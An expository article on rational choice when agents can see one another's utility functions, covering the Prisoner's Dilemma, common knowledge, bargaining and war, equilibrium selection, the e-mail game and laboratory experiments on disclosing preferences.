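# Rational choice when agents can observe one another's utility functions

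## What does it mean for agents to observe one another's utility functions?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the best choice for one agent depends on what other agents choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its first general form in 1944. In real conflicts and negotiations, agents mostly have to guess what the others want. For example, a seller does not know the highest price a buyer would pay, and a government does not know how badly its rival wants to avoid a war. A smaller body of work in economics, philosophy and, more recently, research on cooperation between AI systems studies the case where agents can observe one another's utility functions, which represent their preferences numerically. This removes some conflicts and leaves others unchanged. It also means that an agent may do better by having different preferences, because other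 agents can see them.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game as a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a utility function for each player. A player's utility function assigns a number to every outcome that the players' strategies can jointly produce, with higher numbers for outcomes the player likes better. A strategy is a plan for every point at which the player might have to choose. When each player moves once, without seeing the other's move, a strategy is an action.

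Take two players, Row and Column, who each either cooperate or defect. Row's utility comes first in each cell.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure 100 times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker came up with the story of the two prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists. Whatever the exact numbers, the dilemma arises whenever each player ranks defecting alone first, mutual cooperation second, mutual defection third and cooperating alone last.

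If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for Row whatever Column does, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperating. This argument uses only Row's payoffs. Column can reason the same way from its own payoffs, so both defect and get 1.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could defect and get 4 instead of 3. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other feasible outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-efficient, since both players prefer mutual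 cooperation. Even the lopsided outcomes are efficient; any move away from (4, 0), for example, leaves Row worse off.

### What the numbers carry

The argument just given needed only the order of the numbers. Order is not enough once agents face risk, and von Neumann and Morgenstern solved this by looking at preferences over lotteries. Row's 3 for mutual cooperation then means that Row is indifferent between mutual cooperation for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of defecting alone and a one-quarter chance of cooperating alone, since the lottery's expected utility is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. If an agent's preferences over all such lotteries satisfy certain consistency axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the lottery the agent prefers.

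As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the theorem makes that function unique only up to a positive affine transformation. If *u* represents the agent's preferences, so does *au* + *b*, for any number *b* and any positive *a*. Here are two such rescalings of Column's utilities.

| Outcome | Row | Column | Column plus 10 | Column times 100 |
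|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 13 | 300 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 11 | 100 |
| Row defects alone | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Column defects alone | 0 | 4 | 14 | 400 |

All three versions of Column make the same choices. Defecting still dominates, and Column is still indifferent between mutual cooperation and the three-quarters gamble (0.75 × 400 = 300, and 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 10 = 13). The relative sizes of the steps between outcomes also stay the same. In every version, the step from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is twice the step from cooperating alone to mutual defection. Arbital's *Utility function* gives the example of an agent that assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. An observer learns from these numbers only that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% of the size of the step from none to vanilla.

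When the players move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, Row gains 2. Column gains 2 on the original scale in the table, or 200 on the scale multiplied by 100, and both scales represent Column's preferences equally well. The choice of scale changes what a rule of maximising the sum of utilities would recommend. On the original numbers, it would recommend mutual cooperation, which totals 6, over Column defecting while Row cooperates, which totals 4. With Column's utilities multiplied by 100, it would recommend the second outcome, 400 against 303. A rule that favoured whoever is worse off would depend on the zero point in a similar way: at mutual defection the players are level at 1, but adding 10 to all of Column's utilities puts Column ten ahead.

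*On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) concludes that nothing in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory depends on comparing one person's utility with another's. David Friedman, in a comment at Econlib (2015), likened the arbitrary zero and unit of a utility function to those of Fahrenheit and other temperature scales. The analogy works for a single agent but not for comparing two, because anyone can put two thermometers in the same water and work out how to convert one reading into the other, while no one has found an equivalent method for utilities. Even agents who can see each other's utility functions perfectly therefore cannot tell whose gain is larger, which is an obstacle when they try to choose a joint outcome.

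### Common knowledge and complete information

Row might see Column's utility function with or without Column knowing that Row has seen it. Whether this difference matters depends on the game. Theorists describe such differences using the terms "mutual knowledge" and "common knowledge". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) introduces them with a classroom example. Every student arrives knowing that Peter, the instructor, will be late. His lateness is mutual knowledge, though each student may believe that she alone knows. Then one student says aloud that Peter told him he will be late again. Nobody learns anything new about Peter, but his lateness is now common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end.

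More formally, if E(A) means "everyone in the group knows A", then mutual knowledge of A is E(A), while common knowledge of A requires E(A), E(E(A)), E(E(E(A))) and so on without end. No finite mind could check each item on this list, but the philosopher David Lewis, who published the first full analysis in 1969, showed that agents do not need to. A public event is enough if everyone notices it, it shows everyone that everyone has noticed it, and they all know that they draw the same conclusions from it. The remark in the classroom is such an event. Philosophers still disagree about whether real people ever have common knowledge in the strict sense, and several have developed approximate versions for cases in which people do not.

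Utility functions can be mutual knowledge without being common knowledge. If Row and Column have each secretly obtained a copy of the other's function, both functions are mutual knowledge, but Row may still expect Column to act as if guessing at Row's. If they exchange copies across a table and watch each other read, the functions are common knowledge.

Game theorists say that players have complete information when their utility functions and the rules of the game are common knowledge. This differs from perfect information, which means that players can see every move made so far, as in chess. Row and Column choose without seeing each other's choice, so their information is imperfect even if each knows the other's utility function.

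For a long time, game theorists could hardly model games without complete information. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called the field's near-total restriction to complete information "a major analytical deficiency" and blamed an infinite regress. In his example, two firms compete on price, and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's profits, on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's profits, and so on, with no obvious place to stop.

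Harsanyi handled private preferences by imagining a lottery before the game begins. The lottery determines each firm's costs and how much each firm learns about its rival. Both firms know the odds, but each sees only its own draw. The rival's unknown preferences become a chance move that the firm did not observe, so the enlarged game has complete but imperfect information. This works when the players' beliefs are consistent, meaning that they could all have come from the same lottery. The standard theory of private preferences therefore also assumes some common knowledge, because all the players know the lottery's odds.

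Agents who can observe one another's utility functions have knowledge that textbook game theory ordinarily assumes. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, describes the interpretation that was standard for many years: the players are rational, they play exactly once, and everything relevant about the game, including other players' preferences, is common or mutual knowledge among them. (John Nash's 1950 dissertation offered a second interpretation, in which large populations of players adapt to what they have seen others do and need not know anything about anyone's preferences.) It is unusual to take the assumption literally and ask how agents would get such knowledge and what they would do with it.

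### Money, preferences and decision procedures

When people say that two agents can see each other's "payoffs", they often mean the money, resources or offspring that each agent receives. These material payoffs are usually the easiest thing to observe, but they can differ greatly from utilities. Weibull calls the rules of an interaction together with its material consequences a "game protocol", and reserves "game" for the protocol plus the players' preferences.

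In one of his examples, a proposer can split a sum of money equally with a responder or propose to keep 90% of it. The responder can accept or reject the unequal split, and if they reject it, neither player gets anything. Ignoring ties, each player could rank the three possible outcomes in six different orders, so this one protocol is compatible with 36 different games. For example, a responder who would rather get nothing than 10% is playing a different game from one who wants as much money as possible.

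Whether players face a Prisoner's Dilemma can depend on their preferences, even when the monetary payoffs are fixed. Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017), in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*, consider a payoff table in which both players get €7 if they cooperate and €4 if they defect, while a lone defector gets €8 and leaves the other with €3. If both players care only about their own money, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If each would rather see both get €7 than take €8 and leave the other €3, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. The players cannot learn which of these games they are in from the euro amounts alone.

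The dilemma doesn't need selfish players either, because a utility function represents everything a player cares about, whatever that may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes two saints, one of whom wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogotá. An aid agency will give most if both nominate the same city, less if each nominates the other's city, and least if each nominates her own. Each saint does more for the children she wants to feed by nominating their city, whatever the other does, but when both do so they get the smallest donation.

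An agent's decision procedure, the rule or program that turns its preferences and information into an action, is distinct from its utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reports the standard view that beliefs and desires completely determine what an agent chooses, but adds that this is disputed. Suppose Row faces an almost exact copy of itself in the running game. Two kinds of Row with the same utility function can choose differently. One treats the copy's action as settled, compares its own two options and defects. The other reasons that the copy will do whatever Row does, compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes what an agent supposes when it considers an action from how it scores a gamble once it knows the possible outcomes. A utility function supplies the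 numbers for the scoring but doesn't determine what the agent supposes.

Some economists would deny that there is any gap between preferences and behaviour. In a tradition that goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938, an agent's utility is defined as whatever its behaviour consistently makes more probable, so knowing the utility function would already mean knowing the behaviour. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues that choices cannot define payoffs in this way in game theory, and the running example gives a reason to agree. Row can choose only an action, because the outcome also depends on what Column does. A Row that preferred mutual defection to mutual cooperation would defect just as reliably as the Row in the table. An observer who saw only the defecting could not tell the two apart, although the Row in the table would welcome a binding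 agreement to cooperate and the other would refuse it.

### Fixed and changeable preferences

All of this treats an agent's preferences as given, and game theorists have a good reason to insist on that. Someone might propose to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by supposing that the players would feel too ashamed to defect. But that shame belongs in their utility functions, and with it included, the players were never in a Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a solution only replaces the dilemma with a different game, and people who hope to reason their way out of the dilemma are proposing to become different agents.

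But perhaps an agent can change its own preferences, or can send a representative that wants something else. That choice is then a move in a larger game with two stages. Agents first choose the utility functions that others will see, and then play according to them. This differs from the more familiar ways of altering incentives. An army that shoots deserters changes the consequences of running away, but it doesn't change a soldier's preferences, as coming to love standing firm would.

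An agent that adopts a new utility function has two to keep track of, the original and the new one. Suppose Row adopts a function that gives 2 to defecting alone, where the original gave 4. Row will now cooperate if it expects Column to cooperate, since mutual cooperation gives 3 and defecting alone gives only 2. Whether the change benefited Row is still judged by the original function. Otherwise, any agent could succeed trivially by coming to want whatever it was going to get. If Row adopted a function that gives 1,000 to cooperating alone, and then cooperated alone, it would still get 0 by its original function. Some apparent changes leave an agent's preferences the same, such as multiplying all its utilities by 100.

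## What does common knowledge of preferences settle, and what does it leave open?

When utility functions are common knowledge, nobody can gain by pretending to want something else. This matters most in bargaining, where a buyer would otherwise have a reason to understate what it would pay, and a government to overstate its willingness to fight. But agents may still break their promises, and may not know which of several reasonable outcomes the others are aiming for.

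### Bargaining over a price

Suppose a seller values its painting at $50 and a buyer values it at $70. A sale at $60 would leave each $10 better off. But if each knows only its own valuation, the sale may fall through. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that, under fairly general conditions, no bargaining procedure can rule out such failures.

In Myerson and Satterthwaite's model, each trader knows its own value and treats the other's as a random draw from a known range. Both care only about their expected gain in money, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds any money. Myerson and Satterthwaite looked for a procedure in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more. The revelation principle let them cover every possible procedure at once. For any bargaining game, a broker could ask both traders for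 their values in confidence, work out how they would have played, and carry out the result. If neither trader could gain by playing differently in the original game, neither can gain by lying to the broker. They therefore only had to work out what a broker can achieve when honesty has to be in each trader's interest.

In their main example, scaled up to dollars, each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. If the broker arranges every worthwhile trade, a buyer with a value of $70 gets the painting 70% of the time, because the seller's value is lower that often. This buyer could claim a value of $69 and pay what such a buyer pays, with almost the same chance of a sale. To keep the buyer honest, the broker has to leave a $70 buyer about 70 cents better off on average than a $69 buyer. Added up from a value of zero, these steps require an expected profit of $24.50 for a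 $70 buyer and an average of $16.67 across all buyers. Sellers need the same average profit. But the average gain from trade, which is all the broker has to share out, is only $16.67, half of what is needed to keep both sides honest. Someone outside would have to provide the other $16.67.

Without a subsidy, the best procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. Chatterjee and Samuelson had already studied a simple game that achieves this. Both traders name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its value plus $25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus $8.33. The $50 seller therefore asks for $58.33 and the $70 buyer offers $55, so they don't trade. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail in this way, but they are the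 least valuable and account for only about 16% of the possible gains.

The theorem has exceptions because it assumes that the two ranges overlap and that every value within them is possible. If the seller's value is instead either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3, a fixed price of $2 brings about every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that a trader values an extra dollar equally whatever else it has. They found that efficient trade is possible if the traders' utility functions do not depend too strongly on their private information. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss is at most half the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

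If both values are common knowledge, the broker no longer has to pay anyone to be honest. A seller who can make one final offer will ask for just under $70, and the buyer will accept. If the buyer makes the final offer, the price will be just over $50. The sale goes through either way, but the traders' preferences do not determine how they split the $20 gain. Some procedures don't guarantee a sale at all. If both traders name a price at the same time, any price from $50 to $70 is an equilibrium if both name it. It is also an equilibrium for the seller to ask for $100 and the buyer to offer $0, because neither can get a profitable sale by changing only their own price.

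### Bargaining to avoid a war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) asks why rational governments ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. In Fearon's example, two states can split $100 by agreement or go to war. War costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100, so it is worth $30 to each. Both therefore prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, if state A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the two states the fractions *c*A and *c*B of what is at stake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. This range always exists if war is costly, the states are not fond of gambling, and they can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon doubted that indivisible issues explain many wars, since governments can usually compensate each other or link issues.

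If A can make a single demand and all the payoffs are common knowledge, A demands $70 and B accepts, because B expects only $30 from fighting. Now suppose A thinks there is a three-in-four chance that war would cost B $20 and a one-in-four chance that it would cost B only $5. A low-cost B expects $45 from war, so A could avoid war for certain by demanding $55. But if A demands $70, it has a 75% chance of getting it and a 25% chance of a war worth $30 to A, for an average of $60. A rational A therefore accepts a 25% risk of war, even though there is a split that both sides would prefer to war whatever B's costs are.

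Asking B about its costs would not help, because B would claim to have low costs either way. Fearon finds this pattern in the crisis of July 1914. When Russian officials told Germany that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, German leaders discounted the warning. The German secretary of state wrote to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." A state can make its warning more credible by mobilising troops, but only because mobilising risks war. If B's costs were visible, neither side would need to take that risk.

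Seeing each other's utility functions would not remove all the private information in Fearon's account, because states also keep military secrets. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own recent reforms. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had announced how strong it was, and explaining its war plans would have made them less likely to work. The two governments could have known exactly what each other wanted and still disagreed about who would win.

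Fearon's other main explanation for war does not require private information. He stressed that in these cases "states understand each other's motivations perfectly" and still cannot trust each other to keep to a bargain. Suppose states A and B dispute $100 a year, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. War costs each side $20, once. A has an even chance of winning now, but from next year its chance will be 80%. A permanent even split is worth $500 to each state and fighting now is worth $480 to each, so both would prefer the split. But next year B will be too weak to refuse if A demands $82 a year, and A cannot commit now to demanding less. Even if A gives up the whole $100 this year, peace is worth only $262 to B, so B attacks now.

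### Conflicts that remain

Fearon also described two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. If being shot without firing back is the worst outcome, these are the preferences of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the running example, Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, and learning more about Column's utility function would not change that.

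Knowing another agent's preferences can even prevent cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Fiona must decide whether to help Alan with his harvest before he decides whether to help with hers. Suppose they have the payoffs of the running game. If Fiona knows that Alan is selfish, she can predict that he will not return the favour, so she stays at home and each gets 1. If she could not see his preferences and thought there was at least a one-in-two chance that he was someone who returns favours, she would expect at least 1.5 from helping him, so she would help. Alan would then get 4 if he was selfish, and both would get 3 if he returned the favour.

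Repeated play gives self-interested players a reason to cooperate. Suppose Row and Column play forever, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round. A player who defects gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation is an equilibrium if each round counts at least a third as much as the one before. But defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, and Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that repeated games usually have a vast number of equilibria. They also note that some games, such as nuclear war, are played only once.

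Knowing each other's preferences is not always enough for a good outcome, even when agents want almost the same thing. Conitzer and Oesterheld show this with a game called the Traveler's Dilemma. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its part. The service's overall quality is the lower of the two levels, and people want it to be as high as possible. Each agent's utility is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if its own level is lower than its partner's, or 2 if the levels are equal.

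If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and its partner gets 6. The partner would then do better by choosing 5, which would give it 9 and the first agent 5. Whenever both agents choose the same level *q* above 0, each gets *q* + 2 but could get (*q* − 1) + 4, or *q* + 3, by going one lower. When the levels differ, the agent with the higher one can always gain by matching its partner. The undercutting stops only at 0, where each agent gets 2 and people get the lowest possible quality of service.

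In this game, knowledge of the partner's preferences is partly responsible for the bad outcome. An agent can rule out choosing 7 without knowing anything about its partner. If it thinks the partner might choose 6 or 7, it does better with 6 than with 7, and otherwise it does better by matching the highest level it thinks the partner might choose. To rule out 6 as well, it must know that its partner has ruled out 7, which requires knowing the partner's utility function and that the partner is rational. Each further step down requires another layer of knowledge about what the partner knows. Common knowledge of preferences and rationality provides all these layers, so both agents choose 0.

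The size of the bonus also affects which pairs are equilibria. With a bonus of 1, and half of that for a tie, two agents at the same level *q* would each get *q* + 0.5, and an agent that went one lower would get only *q*. Neither would want to move, so all eight matching pairs would be equilibria. The agents would then have to work out which of the eight to play.

### Choosing between equilibria

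The simplest version of this problem is a game called Hi-Lo.

| | Column: High | Column: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: High** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The players have identical preferences, and both know it. Nearly everyone thinks they should choose High, but this is hard to derive from standard game theory. Both choosing High is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing Low. If Row expects Column to choose Low, then Low is Row's best choice, and Row can suppose that Column likewise expects Row to choose Low. Common knowledge of rationality therefore does not rule out Low.

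The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the regress behind this with a couple, Liz and Robert, who have lost each other in a department store. Robert has a reason to go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will go there. She will go there only if she is confident enough that he will, and so on. In Hi-Lo, High is Row's better choice whenever Row thinks Column is more than 1/11 likely to choose High, but knowing Column's utility function does not by itself give Row even that much confidence.

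The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that people solve Hi-Lo by team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what I expect the other to do?", then finds the best pair of actions for the two players together and does its own part. The best pair in Hi-Lo is High and High, so each chooses High. Team reasoners do not need to predict each other to find this pair, so they avoid the regress.

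Team reasoning still has to explain why Row should ask what "we" should do. Bacharach treated this as a matter of psychology. People sometimes come to see themselves as members of a group, and he thought that strong common interests, as in Hi-Lo, encourage this. His account may explain why people choose High, but it does not show that an agent who never thinks in terms of "we" is making a mistake. Sugden held that people have good reason to do their part only if they are assured that the others are reasoning as a team too. This is sensible, since a team reasoner paired with someone who chooses Low gets 0. But Row then needs a reason to expect Column to reason as a team, and Row's original problem was that it had no reason to expect any particular choice from Column.

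Critics also object that team reasoning justifies too much. If Row and Column treat themselves as a team in the Prisoner's Dilemma and rank mutual cooperation first, team reasoning implies that each should cooperate, although each would do better by defecting. Defenders can reply that the team is now making the choice, while the players' individual preferences are the same. A team also needs its own ranking of outcomes. In Hi-Lo the players agree on one, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma they disagree about whether (4, 0) is better than (3, 3), and their utility functions provide no common scale to settle this.

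There are simpler ways to reach High. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten treated preferring an equilibrium that is better for all players as a separate principle of rational play, but this assumes what team reasoning tries to explain. A player with no idea what the other will do might treat the two actions as equally likely and compare an expected 5 from High with 0.5 from Low. This gives the right answer, but it treats the other player's choice as random. In practice, the players could talk. Neither has any reason to lie about its plans, and Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. Talking helps much less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because Row would want Column to cooperate whatever Row planned to do.

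### What players must know to reach an equilibrium

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) showed that common knowledge of the game is neither necessary nor sufficient for two players to reach a Nash equilibrium. The paper starts by observing that if each player is rational, knows its own utility function and knows what the other will do, their actions form a Nash equilibrium, because each is choosing a best response to the other's actual choice. The players do not need to know anything about each other's preferences.

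Usually, though, players can only guess what others will do. Aumann and Brandenburger call a player's probabilities for the other's actions its conjecture. Their main result for two players is that if the utility functions, the players' rationality and their conjectures are all mutual knowledge, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Here, knowing something means giving it probability 1.

The proof starts with any action that Column thinks Row might choose. That action must be a best response to what Row expects Column to do, because Column knows Row's utility function, knows what Row expects, and knows that Row is rational. The same holds with the players reversed. So each player's conjecture gives weight only to best responses to the other player's conjecture, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

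Agents who can see each other's utility functions have one of the three things on this list. They still need to know that the other is rational, and Aumann and Brandenburger point out that it isn't enough for the other simply to be rational. They also need to know what the other expects them to do, which is harder to learn. Aumann and Brandenburger suggest that a woman buying a car might know this because she knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain. With three or more players, any differences in the players' beliefs must also come from differences in their information, as in Harsanyi's consistent beliefs, and their conjectures about what the others will do must be common knowledge.

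Players may fail to coordinate even when all the conditions hold. In Hi-Lo, suppose each player knows that the other gives it a 1/11 chance of choosing High. Both are then indifferent between High and Low, and their conjectures form an equilibrium. But one might choose High while the other chooses Low, because the theorem guarantees an equilibrium in conjectures, not in actions. Two players who each expect the other to choose Low, and know that they both expect this, also satisfy the conditions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so players can also reach an equilibrium by chance without meeting them.

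### Almost common knowledge

In practice, agents may know each other's preferences only to a few levels, such as "I know that you know that I know." This limit can change what rational agents do, even though a few levels intuitively seem like enough. The economist Ariel Rubinstein gave an example in 1989, the e-mail game. Lederman's *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (2017) discusses a variant with simple numbers.

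A coin toss decides which of two games Row and Column play. In both, a player who chooses A gets 0 whatever the other does, and a player who chooses B alone gets −2. If both choose B, each gets −2 in the bad game and 1 in the good game. Only Row is told which game it is. If it is the good one, Row's computer automatically sends a message to Column's, and each computer then replies to every message it receives. Each message has a one-in-ten chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Each player then sees how many messages its own computer has sent, and chooses A or B.

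If the good game were common knowledge, both choosing B would be an equilibrium worth 1 to each player, and both choosing A would be another, worth 0. But the messages never make it common knowledge, because the last one sent always leaves its sender unsure whether it arrived. If the players are rational and this is common knowledge, they choose A however many messages they have exchanged:

- If Row's computer has sent nothing, Row knows that it is the bad game and chooses A.
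- If Column's computer has sent nothing, Column thinks it 10/11 likely that this is the bad game and 1/11 likely that Row's first message got lost. Even if Row would choose B in the second case, B gives Column an expected −19/11, so Column chooses A.
- If Row's computer has sent one message, Row knows that it is the good game. But it is 10/19 likely that the message got lost, in which case Column will choose A. B therefore gives Row at most −11/19, and Row chooses A.

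The same reasoning applies after two messages, three messages and so on. After many messages, both players know that they are in the good game, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, yet they still choose A.

Weinstein and Yildiz, in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007), showed how general the problem is. In one of their examples, each of two players gets 0.4 if both attack, −0.6 if it attacks alone, and 0 if it does not attack. If these payoffs are common knowledge, the players can rationally expect either a joint attack or no attack. But suppose they learn the payoffs through e-mails, as in Rubinstein's game. If the other possibility at the start was that even a joint attack would lose 0.4, rational players never attack. If it was that attacking would be better whatever the other player did, they always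 attack. In either case, the players could have a thousand levels of knowledge about the payoffs, each knowing that the other knows them and so on, and the right prediction would still depend on a possibility that both had ruled out.

Their theorem concerns rationalizable actions, meaning those that a player could choose if the players' rationality were common knowledge. In a game with finitely many possible states of belief, changing a player's beliefs very slightly, or only at very high levels, can make any of that player's rationalizable actions the only one. So even if a theorist adds a principle that selects High in Hi-Lo, rational players choose Low under some beliefs arbitrarily close to common knowledge of the game. This fragility affects only games with more than one rationalizable action, so defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and quality 0 in the Traveler's Dilemma survive small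 changes in what the players know.

How worrying this is depends on which small changes are realistic. The theorem assumes that every action has some possible payoffs that would make it the best choice whatever others did. Penta (2013) argues in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* that this means dropping all common knowledge about payoffs, which is an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. Weinstein and Yildiz note that the players in their e-mail examples initially gave the true payoffs only a 50% chance. When Kajii and Morris required the true payoffs to be very likely from the start, they could get "never attack" from a nearby game but not "always attack". However, Weinstein and Yildiz found a similar fragility in repeated games in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, even when every player believes that the payoffs are common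 knowledge.

Lederman instead rejects the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge. He compares the e-mail game to a story about two generals who can defeat an enemy only by attacking together and can communicate only by messenger. If they stayed in camp after seventeen successful messages, nobody would call them rational, and in experiments with similar games many people do take the risk after a few messages. Suppose Column thinks it 60% likely that Row is a reckless type who chooses B after a single message, even though B is then a mistake for Row. If Column's computer has also sent one message, B gives Column an expected payoff of 7/19, compared with 0 from A. Column can then rationally choose B, and so can a Row who thinks Column might reason this way. The reckless type need not exist, as long as someone, at some level of "I think that you think", takes the possibility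 seriously. For any finite number of levels, Lederman can build a model in which both players are certain of each other's rationality to that level and still choose B.

Lederman compares common knowledge of rationality to the physicist's assumption that objects are points without size, which simplifies the mathematics and is sometimes harmless. His argument explains how rational players could coordinate on B, but it doesn't show that they will. A player who is confident that the other will choose A is still right to choose A.

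## Do people play differently when they are told one another's preferences?

In most laboratory games, the experimenter tells everyone how much money each outcome pays, and the players have to guess how the others feel about those outcomes. A few economists have instead measured each player's preferences and shown them to the other players. This makes people choose equilibrium actions more often, though still far from always. It does not clearly make them cooperate more, and in some games it probably makes them cooperate less.

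### Guessing without being told

Disclosing preferences matters only if people don't already know what others want. Healy (2024), in *Epistemic Experiments*, measured both people's preferences and their guesses about others' preferences, without revealing either. Participants at Ohio State University compared each outcome of a game with a lottery in which either both players got $20 or both got nothing, and said what chance of the $20 would make the lottery just as good as the outcome. This chance is the participant's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for the outcome, on a scale from 0 (both get nothing) to 1 (both get $20).

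Participants also guessed their opponents' answers. Brunner and colleagues report that, in a 2011 draft of the study, both players correctly guessed how the other ranked the outcomes in only 64% of games. People tended to assume that others were like them. In one of Healy's games, selfish participants guessed that their opponent was selfish 78% of the time, and altruistic participants guessed that theirs was altruistic 67% of the time.

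### Revealing how people rank the outcomes

Brunner and colleagues asked 164 students in Heidelberg to rank eight pairs of payments, such as €7 for each person, or €8 for themselves and €3 for someone else. The students then played four games built from these payments, each once and against a different anonymous opponent. They learned no results until the end. Eighty students saw both their own ranking of the game's four outcomes and their opponent's. The other 84 saw only their own.

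In the table, Row's payment in euros comes first, and the last column gives the equilibria for players who care only about their own money.

| Game | Up, Left | Up, Right | Down, Left | Down, Right | Equilibria if selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Prisoner's Dilemma) | 4, 4 | 8, 3 | 3, 8 | 7, 7 | Up, Left |
| 2 | 5, 8 | 7, 7 | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | No pair of actions |
| 3 | 4, 4 | 8, 3 | 3, 3 | 7, 7 | Up, Left |
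| 4 | 8, 3 | 2, 2 | 7, 7 | 3, 8 | Up, Left and Down, Right |

Only 55% of the students ranked the payments purely by how much money they themselves would get, so many pairs were not playing the selfish version of the game.

Game 3 shows how disclosing preferences could help. Up pays Row more whatever Column does, but Column's best action depends on Row. If Row chooses Up, Column gets €4 from Left and €3 from Right. But if Row would rather both players got €7, Row might choose Down, and then Right is much better for Column. If Column can see from Row's ranking that Row prefers Up whatever Column does, Column has good reason to choose Left.

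Brunner and colleagues analysed only decisions like this one, in which the opponent had a dominant action and the player had a single equilibrium action that was not dominant. In these 147 decisions, students chose the equilibrium action about 29% of the time without disclosure and 51% with it. Among students who never chose an action that was dominated according to their own ranking, the rate rose from 24% to 56%. Disclosure raised the rate in all four games, but the effect was statistically significant by itself only in Game 3.

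Those rates come from the 2017 working paper. *Predicting voluntary contributions by "revealed-preference Nash-equilibrium"* (Wolff, 2025) reports smaller differences for the published article, from 42–47% without disclosure to 51–52% with it. In both versions, the informed students chose the equilibrium action only about as often as if they had tossed a coin.

The students' choices still followed a pattern. The published article, *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more Nash equilibrium play?* (Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau, 2021), reports that maxmin and maxmax strategies were more common than equilibrium ones. A maxmin strategy avoids the outcome the player likes least, and a maxmax strategy allows the one the player likes best. In Game 3, both can differ from the equilibrium strategy. Of the 82 column players, 35 gave the same ranking of the game's four outcomes, with €7 each as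 the best and €3 each as the worst. For them, Right could lead to the best outcome and could not lead to the worst, but Left was the equilibrium action against a selfish Row. In the working paper's analysis, students favoured maxmin and maxmax strategies with or without disclosure, but whether an action was an equilibrium action helped to predict their choices only with disclosure.

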